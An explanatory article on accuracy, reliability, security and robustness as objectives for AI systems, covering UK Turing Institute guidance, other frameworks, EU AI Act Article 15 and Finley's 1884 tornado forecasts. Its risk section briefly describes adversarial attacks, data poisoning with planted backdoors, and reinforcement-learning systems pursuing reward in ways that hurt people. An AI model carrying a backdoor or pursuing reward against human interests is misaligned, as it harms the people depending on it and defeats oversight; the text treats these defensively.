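# Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as objectives for safe AI systems

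## What are the four objectives and where do they come from?

Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are four technical objectives for people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. As a set, they come from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide David Leslie wrote at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Institute published it with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service as the UK's official public-sector guidance on AI ethics and safety, according to a later training workbook, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). Leslie wrote mainly for officials who lead departments and projects, so the guide assumes little technical knowledge.

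Loosely, an accurate system gets most cases right, a reliable one does what its designers intended, a secure one withstands attackers, and a robust one keeps working when conditions turn bad. The exact definitions use a few ideas from machine learning.

### Models, data and classes

Machine learning is an approach to AI in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, an often very large mathematical formula that turns an input into an output. To build a spam filter, for example, a team starts with emails that people have already labelled "spam" or "not spam". The emails the team uses to build the model are the training data. During training, the computer adjusts the numbers inside the formula, called parameters, so that the outputs match the labels more and more closely.

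The team also holds back some labelled emails as test data. Because the filter wasn't trained on these emails, the team can use them to measure how well it handles new mail. Leslie and colleagues suggest using about 60 per cent of the data for training, 20 per cent for testing, and 20 per cent for "validation", which means tuning higher-level settings during development.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, called classes. The spam filter has two classes. When a classifier's job is to detect something, such as spam, a disease or fraud, the class it is meant to detect is called the positive class. This is usually the rarer outcome. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the positive class. If 400 of 10,000 emails are spam, the base rate is 4 per cent, however good the filter is.

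### The 2019 definitions

Leslie's guide has three layers: broad ethical values, four principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), and a framework of procedures for putting both into practice. The four objectives belong under sustainability, which has a social side and a technical side. On the social side, a team assesses how its system will affect people. On the technical side, which Leslie calls "technical sustainability" or simply safety, he tells teams to prioritise accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.

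A model's accuracy is "the proportion of examples for which it generates a correct output". If the spam filter sorts 9,700 of 10,000 emails correctly, its accuracy is 97 per cent and its error rate is 3 per cent. How much error a team can accept depends on the use or on an existing benchmark in the field. Leslie also describes other measures. When some mistakes are more serious than others, a team can give them more weight, and for rare events he points to precision and recall, which focus on the positive class. He adds that any accuracy figure is uncertain because the data contain noise, the model may lack features that matter, and the inputs will change over time.

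Reliability means that a system behaves "exactly as its designers intended and anticipated". Leslie describes it as a measure of how consistently a system keeps to its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. Suppose the specification allows the spam filter to move messages to a junk folder but never to delete them. A filter that occasionally deletes one is unreliable, however well it recognises spam.

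Security means protecting a system's integrity, availability and confidentiality against attackers. Integrity means that no unauthorised person can alter or damage the system's parts. Availability means that the system keeps running and its authorised users can reach it. Confidentiality means that private information stays private. Computer security specialists have worked with these three properties for decades, and none of them is specific to AI.

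Robustness means that a system works reliably and accurately "under harsh conditions". These conditions include attacks, operator mistakes, and cases where a system that learns by trial and error pursues its goal in a skewed way. Because the definition includes reliability and accuracy, robustness is not wholly separate from the other objectives.

Accuracy is the only one of the four objectives whose definition includes a way to calculate it. Leslie defines the "measure" of robustness as the strength of a system's integrity and the soundness of its operation under stress. A team can use that definition to decide what to look for, but not to calculate a score.

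### What makes an objective "operational"

Leslie calls the four "operational objectives" and asks teams to pursue them by testing, validating, verifying and monitoring the system throughout the project. At each stage, the relevant team members also assess their own practices against the four objectives and log the result in a single running document, so that someone can review it later. An operational objective is therefore a property that a team checks and records, whereas a value such as respect for persons only gives the team a direction. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, similarly defines operationalising a principle as making it actionable through specific guidelines, policies, procedures or mechanisms.

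The lifecycle in the 2023 workbook has twelve stages, running from project planning through data analysis, model training and testing to user training, monitoring, and updating or retiring the model. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a short brief on the workbook, shows the safety self-assessment three times on its map of that lifecycle. Repeating the assessment makes sense because safety can decline over time, and a test before launch cannot show whether the filter will still be accurate a year later.

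For a picture of what a record might contain, the best place to look is a proposal to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, borrow a tool from industries such as aviation and energy, the assurance case. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports claims about a system, and the claims together support a goal such as safety. Their sample claims include these:

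- for robustness, that the team has validated the model internally and externally, across a wide range of environments;
- for security, that an independent analyst has carried out extensive penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break in;
- for reliability, that the team has run sensitivity analyses and disturbed the training data, to reduce the risk of the model meeting unfamiliar data in use.

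An auditor can ask for the report behind each of these, but Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that the report may be poor. They imagine a team that claims its stakeholders approved a design, when it only sent them the plans, allowed a week for objections and counted silence as consent. A safety log could be misleading in the same way. In self-assessment, teams also judge their own work, which is a reason to value the independent analyst in the security example.

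Leslie wants the governance of a system to be in proportion to the ethical problems it raises. A spam filter, for example, raises fewer than a model that looks for cancer in blood samples.

### The risks on Leslie's list

Leslie sorts the technical risks into two groups, with concept drift and brittleness as the threats to accuracy and reliability.

Concept drift occurs because most models stop learning once training ends. Their parameters reflect the world as it was in the historical data. When the world changes, a model that used to turn inputs into correct outputs begins to produce errors, possibly quickly and in harmful ways. For instance, spammers change their wording, and last year's filter lets the new messages through. Leslie wants teams to plan for drift before it happens and to learn the available methods for detecting it.

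Brittleness is a weakness of the models themselves. Deep neural networks, the large layered models behind much of modern AI, learn by repeatedly adjusting up to billions of parameters on enormous amounts of data. Such a model may make a serious and unexpected mistake when it encounters an event unlike anything in its training data, because it has no common sense to judge what is relevant. The model's size can also make the mistake impossible to explain. Leslie worries most about automated transport and systems that support medical decisions.

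Under security and robustness he places adversarial attack, data poisoning and misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour.

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make the model get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In Leslie's examples, changing a few pixels makes a model almost certain that a picture of a panda shows a gibbon, or that a stop sign gives a speed limit. Spam filters and malware detectors are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. One family of defences is model hardening, which includes adding altered examples to the training data (adversarial training). Another is runtime detection, which uses an extra component to try to catch altered inputs while the system is in use.

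Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data used to train or test the model and so shapes what it learns. Leslie is especially concerned about attackers planting a "backdoor", which leaves the model working normally until a particular input makes it fail. Filtering out poisoned data helps, but he does not think it is enough, because so much data comes from the internet or crowdsourced labelling, where a project team has little control over who contributed what.

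Misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour, unlike the other two risks, involves no attacker. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, a score that its designers define. The highest-scoring course of action may hurt people, and designers cannot foresee every such case. Leslie recommends extensive simulation before release, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and built-in means for a human to override the system or shut it down. This risk fits under robustness only because Leslie counts skewed pursuit of a goal among the harsh conditions. It could equally count as a failure of reliability, since the designers did not intend the result.

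### How the set changed after 2019

The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy recommended updating the guidance, and the Institute responded with a series of eight workbooks. The sixth, *AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024), covers the same material with examples from transport. The Council of Europe proposal and the guide for the Department for Business and Trade were developed alongside the series. All of them keep the four objectives in some form, but not always under the same heading.

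| Year | Source | Heading | Properties under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Leslie | Safety, as the technical side of sustainability | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness |
| 2021 | Leslie and colleagues | Safety | Sustainability, security, robustness, reliability, accuracy and performance metrics |
| 2023 | Leslie and colleagues | Safety, separate from sustainability | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness |
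| October 2023 | Alan Turing Institute | Sustainability | Safety, security, robustness, reliability, accuracy and performance |
| 2024 | Leslie and colleagues | Safety | Reliability, performance, robustness, security |

The 2021 proposal treats sustainability as part of safety, while the guide of October 2023 treats safety as part of sustainability and also lists it as a separate principle. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the objectives were already grouped under sustainability in 2019 and both later texts make the same real addition, monitoring over time. The 2021 proposal includes "change monitoring", which means checking whether the data or the social setting has shifted since launch, and the 2023 guide repeats this requirement under safety. Concept drift was already a risk to guard against in 2019, but by 2021 watching for it had become part of what a safe system requires.

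The definition of security hardly changes. For robustness, the Alan Turing Institute's October 2023 guide widens "harsh conditions" to "harsh or uncertain conditions" and adds that good documentation keeps a system robust when staff leave. For reliability, it adds a sentence on the need for relevant, high-quality data. The additions on documentation and data extend the definitions beyond the model's behaviour to the organisation around it.

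The definition of accuracy lost more than those of the other three objectives. The 2021 text keeps the share of correct outputs, the error rate and the advice to weigh more serious errors more heavily, but it drops the passages on precision and recall and on noise and uncertainty. The October 2023 definition restores neither passage. It adds that teams should communicate margins of error and expect accuracy to change with scale, which is sensible advice but doesn't replace what was removed. An official who looked up accuracy in the 2023 guide would not learn there that rare events call for different measures.

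The Department for Business and Trade wanted its guide partly because of large language models, which generate text. Yet accuracy is still defined as the share of outputs that are correct. That definition suits a classifier much better than a system that drafts letters, because many different drafts might be acceptable.

By 2024, the accuracy objective goes by more than one name. In the abstract of the safety workbook, Leslie and colleagues list "reliability, performance, robustness, and security", with no mention of accuracy. The Alan Turing Institute's web page for the same workbook uses "performance" in one sentence and "accuracy and performance" a few lines later. The new word may not change the meaning, since the 2023 introductory workbook explains a model's performance as its ability to deliver correct predictions. Still, "performance" is a broader term that can include precision, recall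 or the severity of errors, which accuracy in the strict 2019 sense cannot.

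## How do the four objectives differ?

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads chest X-rays. It labels each scan "possible tumour" or "clear", and a radiologist looks at the possible tumours first. With small changes, this system can do well on any one of the four objectives and fail another.

### Four versions of a scan reader

One version gets 95 per cent of scans right but is inconsistent. The software crops the image at a slightly different, random position before each reading, so the same X-ray can come back "clear" in the morning and "possible tumour" in the afternoon. The hospital can't detect this from the accuracy figure. If it runs the reader twice on the same 1,000 scans, the reader makes about 50 mistakes each time. The runs agree completely if the mistakes are on the same 50 scans, but contradict each other on 100 scans, or 10 per cent, if the mistakes are all on different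 scans. In general, a two-answer system with accuracy *a* (at least one half) can disagree with itself on any share of cases between 0 and 2(1 − *a*).

Another version is consistent but wrong. It flags only shadows wider than 10 millimetres, so a patient with a 6-millimetre tumour gets "clear" every time. Desmond Higham, a mathematician who co-edited a 2026 issue of the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions A* on AI for safety-critical systems, relays a real example from that issue. A large language model asked to draw a clock showing 2.40 may draw one showing ten past ten, because most clocks pictured on the internet show that time. A mistake with this kind of cause tends to recur, so running the system again won't expose it.

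A reader can also cope with poor images and still be easy to tamper with. Suppose it handles X-rays that are too dark, or that show patients who moved or stood at an angle, almost as well as perfect ones. If its server still has the factory password, anyone on the hospital network can replace the model or make it report "clear" for a particular patient, and testing it on more poor images would not reveal this weakness.

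The reverse happens when the hospital guards the reader well and then buys a scanner from a different manufacturer. The new images have higher contrast than anything in the training data, and accuracy drops from 95 to 60 per cent even though every security measure has worked.

| Objective | What it measures | Under which conditions | Is an attacker assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of scans the reader gets right | Those of the test data | No |
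| Reliability | Whether the reader behaves consistently and keeps to its specification | Normal use, over time | No |
| Robustness | Whether the reader stays accurate and reliable | Difficult or changed conditions | Sometimes |
| Security | Whether integrity, availability and confidentiality hold | Attack or unauthorised access | Yes |

The last column affects how a team has to test. Suppose one scan in 10,000 happens to contain a pattern that causes the reader to make an error. The pattern barely changes the accuracy figure if it appears only by chance, but an attacker who knows it can put it into every scan. So it makes sense for a team to measure how often accidents happen, but for attacks it has to ask what the worst possible input would do.

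### Where the definitions overlap

The table separates the four objectives more cleanly than the 2019 definitions behind it do. Leslie, for instance, defines robustness through reliability and accuracy, so robustness describes how well other properties hold up. No one can say whether a scan reader is robust without specifying which property must hold and under what conditions. A team can test, for example, whether the reader stays above 90 per cent accuracy when the X-ray is underexposed.

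There is a further ambiguity about what "holding up" means. Compare two readers on the hospital's old and new scanners:

| | Accuracy on the old scanner | Accuracy on the new scanner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Reader B | 70% | 69% | 1 point |

Reader A is more robust by Leslie's definition, since it is more accurate under the harder conditions. *ISO/IEC 22989* (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, instead defines robustness as the ability of a system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Reader B fits that definition better, although hospitals should not use it. A robustness figure that gives only the loss in performance, without the starting level, can therefore make a poor system look good.

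Leslie's list of risks also doesn't quite match his definitions. The new scanner looks like a clear robustness problem because it changes the conditions the system works in. But he lists concept drift and brittleness, the two risks that best describe it, under accuracy and reliability. None of his examples of harsh conditions involves new equipment. Those examples are open-ended, so a new scanner can still count, but a team that used only the examples might never test for one.

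Adversarial attack falls under both security and robustness, partly because an attacker who alters a few pixels in a scan may not need to break into anything. An authorized user can submit the altered scan in the usual way, and the model, the server and the stored records all stay intact. The answer is false, but it is not obvious that the attack has violated any of the traditional aims of computer security. The two objectives overlap only in part, since theft of patient records is a security failure that leaves the reader as robust as before, and the failure on the new scanner is a robustness failure with no bearing on security. In practice, the danger is that each team can leave adversarial attacks to the other, so that the IT department protects the server, the data scientists test on blurred images, and nobody tests on deliberately altered ones.

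Reliability has the opposite problem, because its definition combines consistency with conformity to a specification. If the specification requires the reader to pass blurred scans to a radiologist without giving an answer, a reader that answers "clear" on every blurred scan is consistent but breaks the specification every time. If the specification requires only 95 per cent accuracy on an annual test, the reader that crops at random can meet it while giving different answers for the same scan from one hour to the next. The two meanings coincide only if the specification requires repeatable answers.

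Leslie also describes a reliable system as one that behaves as its designers *intended*, which may differ from what they wrote down. The designers of the 10-millimetre rule intended to find tumours, and their reader is reliable by the written rule but not by that intention. A team that records "reliable" in its safety assessment should therefore state whether it checked repeatability, the written specification or the purpose behind it.

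### How other frameworks divide the same ground

Other bodies use much the same words for different things. In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which sets out seven requirements. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", covers resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The group thus treats the other three objectives as parts of robustness. It calls a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, which is close to what Leslie means by robustness. It calls a system reproducible if it behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions, and this consistency is the core of Leslie's "reliability".

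The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. Accuracy and robustness both belong under that base, while "secure and resilient" is a separate characteristic. NIST takes several of its definitions from an international technical specification, *ISO/IEC TS 5723* (2022), and they differ from Leslie's in useful ways:

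- Accuracy is closeness to the true value, or to a value that people accept as true. This also works for a number, such as a tumour's width, where "correct" and "incorrect" are too crude. It also admits that the "truth" about a scan may be no more than what several radiologists agreed on.
- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A team can turn that into a figure, for instance the share of months in which the reader ran without a fault.
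- Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under "a variety of circumstances". This is a more realistic aim than the "any circumstances" of *ISO/IEC 22989*, which no system could meet if a team took the words literally.

NIST also warns that improving accuracy can reduce robustness, and vice versa. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events or, where that is impossible, to fail safely. Security includes resilience but also covers avoiding, protecting against, responding to and recovering from attacks.

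*ISO/IEC 22989* defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". Like Leslie's definition, this one combines consistency with intention, so it has the same ambiguity.

Principles written for governments are broader. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019, one of which covers robustness, security and safety together. Under that principle, systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made "safety, security and robustness" one of five principles for existing regulators to apply in their fields. Neither heading mentions accuracy. The white paper does call for systems to function reliably as intended, which presumably includes giving correct answers, but it leaves each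 regulator to decide what error rate is acceptable.

Higham's division is the most unusual. He defines safety as fulfilling functional requirements so as to operate reliably, which is roughly what Leslie calls reliability. For Higham, a robust system adapts to natural or unexpected changes in its surroundings and training data. A secure system withstands "malicious or inadvertent perturbations", so a speck of dust that changes a result from "possible tumour" to "clear" would be a security failure even if nobody attacked the system.

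There is a mathematical case for this definition. Higham describes altering the pixels in a scan of a handwritten sentence, "A robot may not injure a human being", so that an AI system read "not" as "now". To a person, the altered scan looks the same as the original. The model has this weakness whether someone exploits it or random noise triggers it, although noise is far less likely to. The definition is less convenient for assigning work in a hospital, because it would make the security team responsible for errors caused by dust.

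The table below matches three of the scan reader's problems to the closest heading. Some of the wording could also support a different choice.

| Framework | A new scanner lowers accuracy | An attacker alters pixels | The same scan gets different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 2019 | Accuracy and reliability; arguably robustness | Security and robustness | Reliability |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Reliability | Resilience to attack and security | Reproducibility |
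| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Robustness | Robustness or security | Reliability |
| NIST, 2023 | Robustness | Secure and resilient | Reliability |
| Higham, 2026 | Robustness | Security | Safety |

A supplier who promises a "reliable" reader could mean that it works with new scanners or that it gives the same answer when run again, depending on the framework. A buyer is better off asking about each of the three problems by name.

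### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The choice of heading has legal consequences in the EU. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment and obtain the CE marking, as many other regulated products do. A scan reader would normally be high-risk because it is a type of medical device that needs an outside assessment. The duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

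Article 15 names three of Leslie's four objectives: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The more specific duties are these:

- **Accuracy.** The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the permitted means.
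- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For the scan reader, the instructions should include a warning about other manufacturers' scanners.

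Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's future inputs. Suppose the scan reader learns from radiologists' reports, and the radiologists look only briefly at scans it has marked clear. They will record few of the tumours it missed, and their reports will then train it to treat those misses as correct. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15. Six concern the technical and behavioural risks of AI, one concerns process and one concerns documentation.

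The title of Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not mention reliability, but the article partly covers it by requiring consistent performance. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it listed "unpredictable model behaviour" alongside poor accuracy and robustness as risks specific to AI. Legislators were therefore aware of the problem, but did not make reliability a separate objective.

The Act does not specify how good a system has to be. Its preamble ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that passage into guiding questions for providers. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that Article 15 gives neither metrics nor thresholds for robustness. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers AI systems for assessing both tumours and job applications, but it leaves the provider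 to make the first judgement about what is good enough and to choose which accuracy metric to declare.

### The legal line between robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) assigns unintended disruptions to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. The wording supports this distinction, since the robustness paragraph refers to errors and faults and the cybersecurity paragraph refers to attempts by third parties. On this reading, the new scanner belongs to robustness and the altered pixels to cybersecurity, which removes the overlap in Leslie's scheme.

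Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both, which is one reason Nolte and colleagues want to bring the legal and technical vocabularies closer together. Writers on the Act don't all follow the legal usage either. In discussing Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working when users or outsiders deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. It adds that this is only "adversarial robustness" and covers the non-adversarial kind elsewhere, so the disagreement is more about labels than substance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) returns to the expert group's phrase, "technical robustness and safety", which it uses to cover adverse conditions, resistance to manipulation and recovery from failure. The methods it lists include stress tests with extreme loads, monitoring for drift, and chaos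 engineering, in which testers deliberately cause faults in a realistic copy of the working system.

Sorting failures by cause is harder in practice than in theory. Suppose a scan arrives with a few wrong pixels and the AI system misses a tumour. This is a robustness problem if a failing detector produced the wrong pixels, but a cybersecurity problem if a hacker did. The system's calculation is the same in both cases, and the hospital may never find out which it was. Wrong labels in the training data are similarly hard to classify, since they could come from a careless annotator or a saboteur. So is the case of a radiologist who alters scans to hide an earlier mistake, because the act is deliberate but the radiologist may not be an "unauthorised third party".

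Whether a problem is labelled as one of robustness or cybersecurity could affect how strict the duty is. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but requires only that cybersecurity measures be "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks. Read literally, it requires more protection against accidents than against attacks. This odd result is probably unintended, because the article's opening paragraph requires an appropriate level of both robustness and cybersecurity.

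Cybersecurity also has a compliance shortcut that accuracy and robustness lack. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products in general. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added a paragraph to Article 42 under which a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule is older, and the amendment mainly makes it easier to find. The rule applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, so a provider cannot secure the server, ignore adversarial examples and claim full compliance. It would not help the maker of the scan reader, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules.

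### When the duty applies, and the state of the standards

Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. The original start date was 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before the first of those dates. It left the wording of Article 15 alone and changed the timetable:

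| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems lawfully on the market before August 2028 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells even one unit of its scan reader before then can keep selling the same model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include readers for public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption can work against safety. A model that nobody updates is most exposed to concept drift, and if retraining counts as a significant change, providers have a reason to delay it. Medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

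That law may also narrow Article 15's requirements for the scan reader. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where product legislation already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties.

The European Parliament and Council give late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In 2023 the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, by April 2025. A provider would expect these standards to contain the metrics and test methods that Article 15 leaves out, though in late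 2025 *Lost in Vagueness* described how detailed they would be as uncertain.

The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). This standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its own work. It can help the scan reader's maker show that it has a process for testing accuracy, but not that 95 per cent accuracy is enough. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act followed on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard is relevant to Article 15 only through the cybersecurity shortcut.

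On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters particularly for Article 15, because legislators left "appropriate" undefined. The people who write the standards on accuracy and robustness will therefore have a large say in how many missed tumours the law accepts.

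## Why is error rate not enough?

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service, tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When he published the results in July, more than 95 per cent of his forecasts had come true. Critics soon objected to the way he had scored them, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the argument that followed as the start of serious work on how to judge a forecast.

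### Finley's four counts

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways. The table that counts them is now called a confusion matrix in machine learning. Finley didn't draw one up, but Murphy pooled his monthly figures into this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 true positives (hits) | 72 false positives (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 false negatives (misses) | 2,680 true negatives | 2,703 |
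| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

"Positive" and "negative" describe what the forecaster said, and "true" and "false" describe whether the forecast was right. The usual abbreviations are TP, FP, FN and TN. Accuracy is the share of cases in the two "true" cells, so Finley's was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6 per cent, and his error rate was 3.4 per cent.

Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster could have done better by predicting "no tornado" all 2,803 times. That forecaster would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent of the time. He would never have warned anyone of a tornado, yet his error rate would have been about half of Finley's.

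"Never" scores higher because switching to it would have turned Finley's 72 false alarms into correct forecasts and his 28 hits into misses, a net gain of 44 correct answers. Both forecasters get the 2,680 true negatives right, so those cases don't affect the comparison, even though they make up nearly all of both scores. A system beats "never" on accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are right (TP > FP), and only 28 of Finley's 100 alarms were.

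He did beat "never" in one part of the trial. In his eight-hour forecasts for May he gave only ten tornado warnings, and eight were correct. His accuracy was 98.6 per cent, against 97.5 per cent for "never". Ten warnings are too few to prove much, but they show that a forecaster can beat "never" even when the event is rare. To do so on accuracy, however, most of the warnings must be right, and a warning service can be worth having even when most of its warnings are wrong.

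Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat the two forecasts as equally difficult, when "no tornado" is nearly always a safe forecast. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the argument, blamed the averaging of "heterogeneous classes of predictions". Finley was right in 99.1 per cent of his "no tornado" forecasts and 28 per cent of his tornado forecasts. He made 27 times as many "no tornado" forecasts, so his overall average is close to the higher figure.

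### Two kinds of error in one number

Finley's 95 errors consist of 72 false alarms and 23 misses, but the error rate uses only their sum. Two invented forecasters with the same sum show how much that leaves out:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 | 96.6% |
| Forecaster B | 51 | 95 | 0 | 2,657 | 96.6% |
| Forecaster C | 0 | 44 | 51 | 2,708 | 96.6% |

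Forecaster B catches every tornado, while Forecaster C catches none and raises 44 false alarms, which is worse than never issuing a warning. Accuracy alone would not help a town choose between them. Measures that separate the two kinds of error, such as precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of tornadoes found), would show the difference.

### What a miss costs

Error rate also gives every error the same weight. A false alarm in 1884 might have stopped work in a district for an afternoon, while a missed tornado could have left a family in its path without warning.

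Say that one miss does as much harm as *k* false alarms. Finley's total cost, measured in false alarms, is then 72 + 23*k*. The cost of "never" is 51*k*, since it misses every tornado. Finley's forecasts are the better choice when

72 + 23*k* < 51*k*, which means *k* > 72/28, or about 2.6.

So if a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, Finley's forecasts are better than never warning. Warning every district every time would produce 2,752 false alarms and no misses, which is better than his forecasts once a miss is more than about 117 times as bad.

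| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Finley | Never warn | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 | 2,752 |
| 200 | 4,672 | 10,200 | 2,752 |

The top row is just the error count, so a team that reports only accuracy is assuming that *k* is 1, even if no one on the team believes it. The total-cost metric that Leslie suggests makes the choice of *k* explicit.

Somebody still has to choose *k*, and people saw early on that this is hard. The philosopher C. S. Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per forecast in 1884. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community". He wanted to compare what people gained by acting on the forecasts with what they would have gained from experience and weather signs. H. H. Clayton, who verified forecasts at an observatory near Boston, liked the approach but noted that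 the consequences were hard to value in dollars. A rough answer is often enough. For example, a town only needs to believe that a miss is between 3 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm to prefer Finley's forecasts to both "never" and "always".

The break-even point depends on how accurate the records are. Finley admitted that his reports, from just over 800 stations, were incomplete. If ten of his 72 false alarms were correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, he had 38 hits and 62 false alarms, and the break-even point falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

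### The base rate of the test set

Finley caught 55 per cent of the tornadoes (28 of 51) and gave a false alarm in 2.6 per cent of the periods without one (72 of 2,752). If those two rates stay fixed and the base rate is *b*, his accuracy is

0.549*b* + 0.974(1 − *b*).

With his actual base rate of 1.8 per cent, this gives 96.6 per cent. If tornadoes struck in one period out of ten, the same forecaster would score 93 per cent, and if they struck in every second period, 76 per cent. The score for "never" would drop from 98 to 90 and then to 50 per cent. As tornadoes become more common, Finley's accuracy falls, but he goes from slightly behind "never" to 26 percentage points ahead of it.

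An accuracy figure therefore means little unless compared with the score for always giving the more common answer. Clayton made a similar point in 1889, arguing that forecasts have value only to the extent that they do better than well-known facts about the local climate. He later complained that success percentages were not a fair way to compare places, because they ignored how often the weather in question occurred in each. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, some districts in Finley's results scored 100 per cent for all three months, which a district with no tornadoes and no warnings does automatically.

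The same problem can arise when an AI team builds a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Teams have a good reason to do this, since a random sample might contain too few positive cases to learn anything from. But the accuracy on that test set won't carry over to a hospital where one scan in a hundred shows a tumour. The formula above can convert the figure if the two rates stay the same, but they may not. For example, the tumours in the test set might be larger and easier to see than those in a screening programme.

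### Averages over groups

Leslie warns that the data used to train and test a system may not represent the population it will serve, which can lead to discriminatory results. Accuracy can hide this because it is an average over whoever happens to be in the test set.

A scan reader might be right for 97 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of children. On a test set of 900 adults and 100 children, its accuracy is 94.3 per cent. With 990 adults and 10 children it is 96.7 per cent, and with no children it is 97 per cent. Its accuracy rises only because the test set includes fewer children, and the reader is equally bad for children in all three cases.

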